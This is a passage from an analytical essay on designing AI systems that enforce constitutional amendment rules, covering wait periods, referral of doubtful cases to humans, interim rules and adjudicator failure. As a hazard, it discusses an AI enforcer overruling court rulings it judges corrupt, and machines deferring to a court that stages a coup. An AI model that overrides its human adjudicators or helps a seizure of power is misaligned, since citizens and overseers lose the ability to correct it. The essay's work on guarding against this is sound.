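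Lido makes the wait depend on how many people object. People deposit ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and receive a token called stETH in return. Holders of a separate token vote on how Lido works, so the depositors could lose money through decisions in which they have no vote. Under a system called dual governance, which Lido introduced in 2025, depositors can object by locking up their stETH. Once the locked share passes 1 percent of all stETH, the delay is

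5 + 40 × (locked percentage − 1) / 9 days

so it grows from 5 days at 1 percent to 45 days at 10 percent. If 5 percent of stETH is locked, the delay is about 23 days. At 10 percent, Lido's decisions stop taking effect until the objectors have had time to withdraw their money.

An enforcer could copy the idea by lengthening the wait as more citizens signed a petition against the amendment. Uncontroversial amendments would then pass quickly, and a few objectors could not hold up the rest. But Lido's objectors can object anonymously from anywhere and leave with their money, while citizens may have to sign publicly and can't take their share of the country with them. In a country where people are afraid to sign, a usurper's amendment would look uncontroversial and get the shortest wait. A safer design would set a long minimum wait for dangerous amendments and let objections extend it.

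### What waiting costs

A wait delays every genuine amendment to catch a few fakes. With a single check that has an α of 5 percent and a β of 10 percent, and a prior of 80 percent, 72 genuine amendments and one fake pass out of 100 claimed. As in the earlier example, a year without a genuine amendment does 1 unit of harm, and a usurper does 5 units a year for eight years, or 40 units. The table uses the same 20 percent weekly chance of exposure as before.

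| Length of wait | Harm from delaying genuine amendments | Harm prevented if objectors can always get through | Harm prevented if they can get through in half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 weeks | 17 | 37 | 19 |
| 26 weeks | 36 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 year | 72 | 40 | 20 |

A 12-week wait is clearly worthwhile if objectors can always get through, and barely worthwhile if they can get through half the time. In either case, a year's wait does more harm than it prevents.

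On these figures Sweden's waits look far too long, but the example ignores that an election also tests whether support for a change lasts. Some fakes are also much more harmful than the one in the example. If a usurper would stay for 50 years, a year's wait could prevent up to 250 units of harm while causing 72. An assembly that knows about the wait can also plan for it, for example by voting this year to change the rules for next year's election.

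The average also doesn't show who is harmed by the delay. In Pennsylvania, for example, abuse victims have waited years for their amendment. People who oppose a change, or are doing well under the old rules, lose nothing by waiting.

Incumbents often benefit from a wait for the same reason. If the country lawfully shortens the presidential term, the president can stay until the wait is over, and may use the time to bribe or arrest members. But a wait works against an incumbent who needs an amendment to stay in office. In the term-limit example, the president's term would end during the wait, and confirming a genuine repeal the following month would not put the president back in office.

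A constitution can therefore apply the longest waits to changes that benefit the people in power. For example, under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a law changing congressional pay can't take effect until after the next House election. Zimbabwe's bar on lengthening a sitting president's term goes further, since in effect it delays any extension until someone else is president.

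If objectors can renew a wait, it may turn into a veto. Suppose each objection adds four weeks, and there is a 90 percent chance that someone will object again before the four weeks are up. The wait will then average 40 weeks, even if every objection is baseless. A president who can pay people to object could make that chance 100 percent. Designers could cap the total wait, or extend it only for evidence the enforcer has not seen before. Human reviewers could use the time to examine that evidence, but they would also need a deadline.

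### When the time runs out

When a wait ends, the running total may still be between Wald's two boundaries. The enforcer could then apply its ordinary acceptance threshold, but legal systems usually set a default instead. Either the amendment takes effect unless somebody stops it, or it lapses unless somebody confirms it.

Most blockchain projects use the first default. Sweden uses the second, so a pending amendment fails unless the newly elected Riksdag votes for it. In the United States, Ballotpedia counts nine states where the legislature has to approve an amendment in two successive sessions before the voters decide. The second legislature can defeat the amendment by voting no or by not holding a vote.

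The default outcome when a delay period ends affects who gains from obstruction. If amendments take effect by default, a usurper has to keep objectors quiet until the deadline. If they lapse by default, an incumbent can defeat a genuine amendment by keeping the confirming body from meeting, without producing any evidence against the amendment.

Suppose the wait is 12 weeks and objectors can get through in half of cases. With an 80 percent prior, the single check again lets through 72 genuine amendments and one fake. If amendments that pass take effect by default, the fake has a 53 percent chance of surviving the wait, so the expected harm is about 21 units. If they lapse by default, suppose no fake is confirmed but incumbents stall a fifth of the genuine amendments. Losing a genuine amendment does 2 units of harm, so the total is about 29, and taking effect by default is better. With a 20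 percent prior, 18 genuine amendments and four fakes pass the check. The harm is about 85 units if they take effect by default and 7 if they lapse.

Those totals treat all amendments alike, but a constitution could use both defaults. An amendment that gives the incumbent more time or power, or changes the amendment rule, could lapse unless a newly elected assembly confirms it. The incumbent's allies will want to hold that vote, so the amendment is unlikely to lapse through neglect. An amendment that limits the incumbent could take effect unless somebody produces evidence of fraud before the deadline, so the incumbent could not defeat it by delay. The enforcer would have to classify each amendment correctly, and could apply the lapsing rule to any package that contains both kinds of change.

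An enforcer could also leave an undecided amendment pending, but this can lead to strange results. Congress proposed the Twenty-seventh Amendment in 1789 without a deadline, and it became law in 1992, when enough states had ratified it. An enforcer checking that amendment would have had to authenticate some votes that were two centuries old and others from the same month. It would also have had to decide whether ratifications 203 years apart counted as agreement between the states. If an amendment lapses instead, its supporters have to win again, but the evidence will be recent and the people who cast the votes can answer questions about them.

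## Referring doubtful cases to humans

If the evidence is still inconclusive when a wait ends, an enforcer can refer the amendment to a court, a committee or the electorate to decide. People take time and make mistakes of their own, so the enforcer needs a rule for when to ask them.

### When to refer

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, gave such a rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let h be the harm that referring a case does. Accepting an amendment that is genuine with probability p does an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_A, as before, and rejecting it does p × C_R. The enforcer should do whatever causes least harm, so it accepts when

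p > 1 − h / C_A

and rejects when

p < h / C_R

The enforcer refers cases between the two thresholds, a range called the referral band, to humans. If a false acceptance does 20 units of harm (C_A), a false rejection 1 (C_R) and a referral 0.25 (h), the enforcer accepts an amendment that is more than 98.75 percent likely to be valid and rejects one that is less than 25 percent likely to be. The president's repeal, at 86 percent, is inside the band. Accepting it would do an expected 2.8 units of harm, rejecting it 0.86, and referring it 0.25. If h were above about 0.95, there would be no band, because at every probability either accepting or rejecting would do less expected harm than referring.

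In the earlier example with a separation of 3 and an 80 percent prior, the enforcer's errors did 22 units of harm per 100 claimed amendments. With this referral band, it would send about 29 of the 100 to humans. On its own authority, it would accept only 0.6 percent of fakes and reject only 1 percent of genuine amendments. Total harm would fall to about 10 units, 7 of them from the referrals.

That saving is real only if h includes all the expected harm after the enforcer refers the case. Suppose a court takes 12 weeks, accepts 2 percent of fake amendments and rejects 10 percent of genuine ones. For an amendment that is 80 percent likely to be genuine, the risks of false acceptance and false rejection each add 0.08 to h. If a false rejection does its 1 unit of harm over two years, the delay adds about 0.09, for a total of about 0.25.

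Strictly, h is higher for more suspicious amendments, because the court's mistakes about fakes do 20 times as much damage as its mistakes about genuine amendments. Allowing for this moves the limits to about 34 and 98.9 percent. If the court accepted 10 percent of fakes, the lower limit would rise to 72 percent. An enforcer should reject more amendments outright when the court it refers cases to is easy to fool.

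The court may also err more often on referred cases than it usually does, because the enforcer refers only the hard ones. Judges who read only the clerk's file have the same evidence that left the enforcer unsure. They would do better if they could question the clerk under oath or order a recount.

### California's petition check

California uses a referral band for petitions, including those that propose constitutional amendments. In 2026 an amendment needed 874,641 valid signatures to reach the ballot. Each county first checks a random sample of 500 signatures or 3 percent of those it received, whichever is greater, according to the California Secretary of State. Counties with fewer than 500 check them all. The state then projects the total number of valid signatures. A petition fails if the projection is below 95 percent of the requirement and qualifies if it is above 110 percent. If the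 projection falls in between, counties check every signature, for which section 9031 of the California Elections Code allows 60 working days. Counties may stop early once they have verified enough signatures, but no rule lets them stop because a petition seems certain to fail.

In April 2026, an amendment on voter identification passed the upper limit of 962,106 projected valid signatures and went forward without a full check (California Secretary of State, 2026). An amendment on home loans for University of California staff fell just short of that limit. Counties sampled 50,971 of the home-loan amendment's 1,265,584 signatures and projected that 955,368 were valid, or 109 percent of the requirement (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26186*). The state ordered a full check, due by 2 October.

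In 2014, hospitals needed 807,615 signatures for a constitutional amendment to make a fee arrangement permanent. A sample projected only 787,693 valid signatures, but a full check found about 807,950, according to Calitics' *Report #5 on the Six Californias Signature Verification Process* (2014). The amendment qualified by about 335 signatures, and voters approved it in 2016. A rule that rejected any amendment whose projection fell below the requirement would have blocked it.

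Duplicate signatures help explain why the sample was off. California Healthline's *Hospital Funding Measure Won’t Qualify in Time for November 2014 Ballot* reports that the sample contained too many of them. The chance that a 3 percent sample includes both copies of a duplicated signature is roughly 1 in 1,100, so each pair found represents about 1,100 pairs in the whole petition. In the 2026 figures for Los Angeles County, three duplicates among 10,777 sampled signatures lowered the projection by about 3,200. One or two extra duplicates in each large county can change a petition's outcome.

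The full check can also confirm a failure. Opponents of a law on transgender students' rights needed 504,760 signatures for a referendum to repeal it. The sample indicated that they were 22,178 short, according to the ACLU of Southern California. After a full check they were still 17,276 short, based on the count in Education Week's *Foes of Transgender Law Fail to Get Enough Signatures* (2014).

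Campaigns whose projected count falls below the band get no full check. A proposal to split California into six states had a projected 752,685 valid signatures, and KQED reported that this was 14,550 too few for a full check. Its sponsor, Tim Draper, told The Washington Times (2014) that a full check would show he had enough. He would have needed almost 55,000 more than the sample projected. The hospitals' full check had added about 20,000, so he was probably wrong, but he could not find out under the rule. eBenchbook reproduces a Colorado statute whose band runs from 90 to 110 percent. Draper's petition, at 93 percent, would have received a full check there.

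The hospital projection was off by 2.5 percent of the requirement and the referendum projection by 1 percent. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, and the state has no other information about the petition. A petition at California's 95 percent limit has about a 2 percent chance of meeting the requirement, and one at the 110 percent limit has about a 0.003 percent chance of falling short. Under Chow's rule, those limits make sense only if wrongly qualifying a petition is about 700 times as harmful as wrongly failing one. That seems far too high, because the only result of wrongly qualifying a petition is that people get to vote on it. Colorado's symmetrical band implies that the two errors are equally harmful, which is easier to defend.

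An enforcer's designers therefore shouldn't copy California's percentages, but they could copy how its full check works. The full check examines signatures that the sample missed, so it has better evidence, but it takes longer. Ballotpedia's *California Constitutional Revision Initiative (2026)* lists the state's suggested filing dates for that year's ballot as 17 April for petitions that need only a sample and 12 January for those that need a full check. The hospitals' vote moved from 2014 to 2016. Their association said this did no harm, because the existing fee ran until the end of 2016. A group with a more urgent problem would have given h a higher value.

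### Leser and Koehler

Judges also have to choose which error to risk. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), opponents of women's suffrage asked the United States Supreme Court to disregard the Nineteenth Amendment. They argued in part that the legislatures of Tennessee and West Virginia had broken their own procedural rules when they ratified it. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the states' official notices of ratification bound the secretary of state, and that the secretary's proclamation bound the courts.

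A court that follows this rule never wrongly rejects an amendment that officials have certified, but it accepts every fake that they certify. That risk was small in 1922. Dozens of states had each sent notice, two more had ratified since the proclamation, and nobody doubted that the legislatures had voted. In the term-limit example, the same rule would have the court treat the clerk's certificate as conclusive, even though the enforcer doubts the certificate itself.

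The Iowa Supreme Court took the opposite risk in *Koehler v. Hill* (1883). Iowans had voted by about 155,000 to 126,000 to ban the sale of alcohol in their constitution. The judges found from the legislature's journals that the Senate had passed a version containing the words "or to be used", which were missing from the text that voters approved. They declared the amendment void. The legislature banned alcohol by ordinary law a year later, so the amendment's supporters got most of what they wanted. An ordinary law would not have been enough if the amendment had concerned something that only the constitution can change, such as a term limit.

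If an enforcer refers an amendment because of a copying mistake, a court that follows *Leser* will accept it and one that follows *Koehler* may well reject it. Referral alone doesn't settle how much proof an amendment should need. The constitution would have to give its human adjudicators a standard too, preferably one that weighs the harms of false acceptance and false rejection the same way the enforcer's does. Otherwise a usurper or an incumbent who knew which way the court was likely to rule could benefit just from getting a case referred.

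### When the law is unclear

More evidence doesn't help when the dispute is about what the law means. In Zimbabwe, everyone could read the amendment, but people disagreed about whether it needed a referendum. In an appendix on ambiguous cases, Davidson and colleagues consider three ways for an AI system to interpret an unclear rule and see a danger in each.

Trying to work out what the rule's author intended would give the author too much power, because authors can have intentions that nobody else could find in the text. A drafter who privately meant a term limit to exempt the founding president could tell the enforcer so years later.

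The enforcer could instead predict what an appointed committee would decide. Davidson and colleagues call this natural for law, since courts already have that role, but they warn that full deference "could allow the committee to stage a coup". If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the president today, the army would probably ignore it, whereas machines trained to defer completely to the court would obey.

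Finally, the system could adopt whatever interpretation of the text seemed reasonable to it. Somebody might then find a loophole that the drafters had missed. A literal reader might accept drafting like Zimbabwe's "notwithstanding" clause. Designers could train the system to treat loopholes as unreasonable, but according to the report, those judgments would probably become difficult quickly.

The report's firmest recommendation is to look for hard cases in advance, including absurd ones, and test both the rules and the AI on them. A country could test its enforcer on the disputes in Iowa, Ecuador and El Salvador before giving it any power, and publish the answers. Citizens who disliked an answer could then change the rule while they still controlled the agencies. Even so, according to the report, testing won't uncover every hard case.

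### Predicting judges who act in good faith

Davidson suggests repairing the committee approach by having the AI predict how the judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. He explains in the AXRP interview that without this condition, an AI that predicted the Supreme Court's rulings would join a coup if the whole court decided to stage one. Filan replies that good faith is hard to define. Davidson answers that the law already relies on ideas such as reasonable judgment, and that AI can work with vague ideas much as people do.

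In El Salvador, an enforcer that predicted how the replacement judges would rule would have accepted their decision that President Bukele could stand again. An enforcer that instead predicted how judges acting in good faith would rule would probably have avoided this mistake, because the text so clearly banned consecutive re-election.

The condition helps much less when honest judges disagree. Bad faith need not explain why *Leser* and *Koehler* came out differently. A president can also pack a court with people who sincerely believe in an all-powerful presidency. Their good-faith rulings would favour the president, so the condition guards against bribery and threats but not against the selection of sympathetic judges. Designers could tell the enforcer to imagine different judges, such as those who sat before the dispute began, but then the designers would be choosing the judges themselves.

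Filan's objection becomes more serious when the real court has already ruled. If the enforcer predicts that a court acting in good faith would have ruled differently, it must either obey judges it thinks are corrupt or overrule them. Suppose 2 percent of the court's rulings are corrupt, and the enforcer detects 90 percent of those but also mistakes 5 percent of honest rulings for corrupt ones. In 1,000 rulings, it would overrule 18 corrupt ones and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the rulings it overruled would be honest. The mistake rate may be higher than 5 percent when a model faces a skilled lawyer, since Coan and Surden's models readily changed their answers in response to counterarguments.

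More importantly, the country refers cases to humans so that they can correct the enforcer, and they can't do that if the enforcer can dismiss their rulings. In a more cautious design, if the court's ruling differed sharply from the prediction, the enforcer would send the case to another human body and explain why. In the example, 49 honest rulings would get a second review, which would take time but wouldn't let the enforcer overrule the court.

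### A court, a mixed panel or the voters

*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes that AI companies set up small courts to interpret the rules they write for their models. Five to seven full-time staff would hear cases that users, or the model itself, had flagged as unclear. They would publish their reasons, and later models would learn from the rulings. Darmon and Reed want to avoid the problems of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post. The board decided fewer than 250 cases in five years, partly because its well-known members worked part time. Meta could also decline its recommendations.

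An enforcer of a constitution would refer far fewer cases, so the reviewers' independence would matter more than the volume of cases. Darmon and Reed put their court inside the company because the court's rulings have to change how the model behaves. The equivalent for a state would be a panel inside the agency that runs the enforcer, and the president might control that agency. Darmon and Reed do say that outsiders, government officials or elected members could sit on such a court later.

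The idea of letting users flag cases is worth copying. Chow's rule refers a case only when the enforcer's own confidence is low, so an overconfident enforcer would accept doubtful amendments without referring them. If a tenth of the assembly, say, could also force a referral, overconfidence would do less damage. The number of such referrals would need a limit, or a minority could use them to stall every amendment.

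The choice of adjudicator affects how easily someone can capture it, how fast it decides and how likely it is to cause lockout.

| Fallback adjudicator | Capture | Speed | Lockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional court | Whoever appoints or removes the judges can capture it | Weeks or months | Likely if the court loses its quorum or demands near-perfect paperwork |
| Mixed panel | Harder, if rival bodies choose the members | Similar, but slower if members deadlock | Possible if one body refuses to name its members |
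| New popular vote | No judges to replace, but whoever runs the count or controls the press has an advantage | Usually months | Unlikely while the country can hold elections |

A mixed panel might have three judges, three members named by opposition parties and three citizens drawn by lot, with five votes needed for a decision. Suppose a usurper has an independent 10 percent chance of capturing each group, and the members of each group vote together. Five votes require at least two groups, so the usurper has about a 2.8 percent chance of capturing the panel, compared with 10 percent for a court alone. If each group also has an independent 10 percent chance of failing to turn up, the chance that at least two are absent is again about 2.8 percent. As with separate checks, the benefit shrinks if one party can influence several groups at once.

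Sending every doubtful amendment to a popular vote could let a president bypass the assembly. Suppose a president has the support of 55 percent of voters but not of two thirds of the assembly. A forgery good enough to leave the enforcer unsure would send the amendment to the voters, who could pass it without the assembly's approval. So a popular vote should confirm only the step that the voters were supposed to take. If the enforcer is unsure whether the assembly voted, the assembly should vote again, in public.

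The voters also can't easily answer a question about the past. Their approval in June doesn't prove that they approved the same amendment in March, although few people would care if the count is honest. A court is better suited to decide whether the constitution allows a change at all. If the doubt is about the count, a recount might settle it within a week.

### Which rule holds meanwhile

In 2022, California went to court over whether a law could take effect while officials were still checking a petition against it. A campaign had filed a million signatures, of which 623,212 had to be valid, for a referendum on a law that let a new council raise wages for fast-food workers. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2023, before the counties' deadline for checking a sample of the signatures. Ballotpedia's *Two veto referendum campaigns and California executive departments disagree* reports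 that both sides agreed that a verified petition would suspend the law until the vote. The campaign argued that filing the signatures had already suspended it, while the state planned to enforce it until officials verified them. A judge blocked the law until a hearing.

The dispute arose because voters had replaced the original wording of the referendum clause in 1966, and the new wording didn't make clear whether a law is suspended while signatures are being verified. If filing is enough to suspend a law, anybody who can pay for enough signatures can block one for weeks, even if most of the signatures are invalid. If the law stays in force until verification is complete, a government can delay the suspension by checking slowly.

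An enforcer with no interim rule would have the same problem at noon on the president's last day. Suppose it is 86 percent sure that the repeal is genuine, and the court will take 12 weeks to decide. Using the earlier harm estimates, keeping the president in office until then does an expected 0.08 units of harm, and removing the president does 0.10. This slightly favours keeping the president, but it assumes that a possible usurper would not influence the court during those 12 weeks. If the president intimidated the judges, and their chance of accepting a fake repeal rose from 2 to 10 percent, the expected harm of keeping the president would rise by 0.22. The interim rule should then be that the term ends at noon.

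Somebody has to govern while humans decide a doubtful case. The constitution could name a caretaker, such as the speaker of the assembly, who could pay salaries and respond to disasters but could not appoint judges, postpone elections or interfere with the enforcer. The caretaker should not be eligible for the presidency if the repeal fails. Otherwise the caretaker would have a reason to make a genuine amendment look doubtful.

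The interim rule must also specify who hears the case. If a disputed amendment replaces the constitutional court, the new judges can't decide whether it is genuine, because a usurper could then forge an amendment that appoints the judges who will rule on it. But the old judges would be deciding whether to keep their jobs. Disputed amendments about the court should therefore go to a different body, which the constitution must name in advance.

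### When no adjudicator remains

A court can stop working without anyone abolishing it. When South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon in December 2024, three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats were empty, and the law required seven judges to hear a case. The court could proceed only because it had suspended that requirement two months earlier, in another dispute. The acting president refused to fill the seats, and parliament impeached him as well. His replacement filled two of them. An enforcer that needed a ruling from seven judges could have waited indefinitely.

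If the adjudicator no longer exists and the enforcer rejects every referred amendment, the country may be unable to amend its constitution. Accepting them all instead would give a usurper a reason to get rid of the adjudicator. A list of successor adjudicators makes both problems less likely. Suppose each body on the list has a 1 percent chance per year of ceasing to exist. A single court then has about a 39 percent chance of disappearing within 50 years, while three bodies that fail independently have about a 6 percent chance of all disappearing. A revolution could remove all three at once, so it would help if at least one did not depend on the national government. In a federal country, regional assemblies might qualify.

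Ethereum, the blockchain that Lido and Beanstalk run on, has faced such cases without an official adjudicator. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's program paid out money before it updated the balance, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The program also prevented the attacker from moving the stolen ether for about four weeks.

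During that time people argued over whether to intervene. In an informal vote weighted by ether holdings, more than 80 percent of the vote favored a reversal, but the voters held only about 5 percent of all ether. Developers wrote new software that moved the money to where investors could reclaim it, and most of the people running the network installed it on 20 July. Those who thought nobody should override the code kept running the old version, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

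Ethereum's users made the opposite choice after an accident in November 2017. Hundreds of digital wallets built by the company Parity relied on one shared piece of code. A user gained control of that code and deleted it, apparently by mistake. This locked the owners out of more than 500,000 ether, worth about $150 million, though no one else could take it either. In 2018 a proposal to restore the code lost an informal vote by about 55 percent to 39. The developers never adopted it, and the ether is still locked.

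Reversing the DAO theft resembles correcting a false acceptance, while Parity's frozen wallets resemble a lockout that nobody repaired. The size of the loss doesn't explain the difference, because more money was at stake in the Parity case at the prices of the time. The DAO theft had a culprit, a deadline and many victims, whereas the Parity freeze had no deadline and hurt fewer people. By the time of the freeze, users had also seen the DAO reversal split the network. Human adjudicators without a written standard may respond more to urgency than to harm, which would leave a slow lockout unrepaired.

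In both cases the people who ran the network could decide, because each of them could choose which software to install. Citizens wouldn't have that choice if an enforcer controlled the army. Designers could give them a substitute, for instance by letting two thirds of the regional assemblies suspend the enforcer's control over amendments for a year if no adjudicator was left. Officials and soldiers would then have to judge for themselves which amendments were genuine, as they do now. The assemblies would need a way to authenticate their votes that the enforcer doesn't run. Otherwise, a fault in the enforcer could block its suspension.
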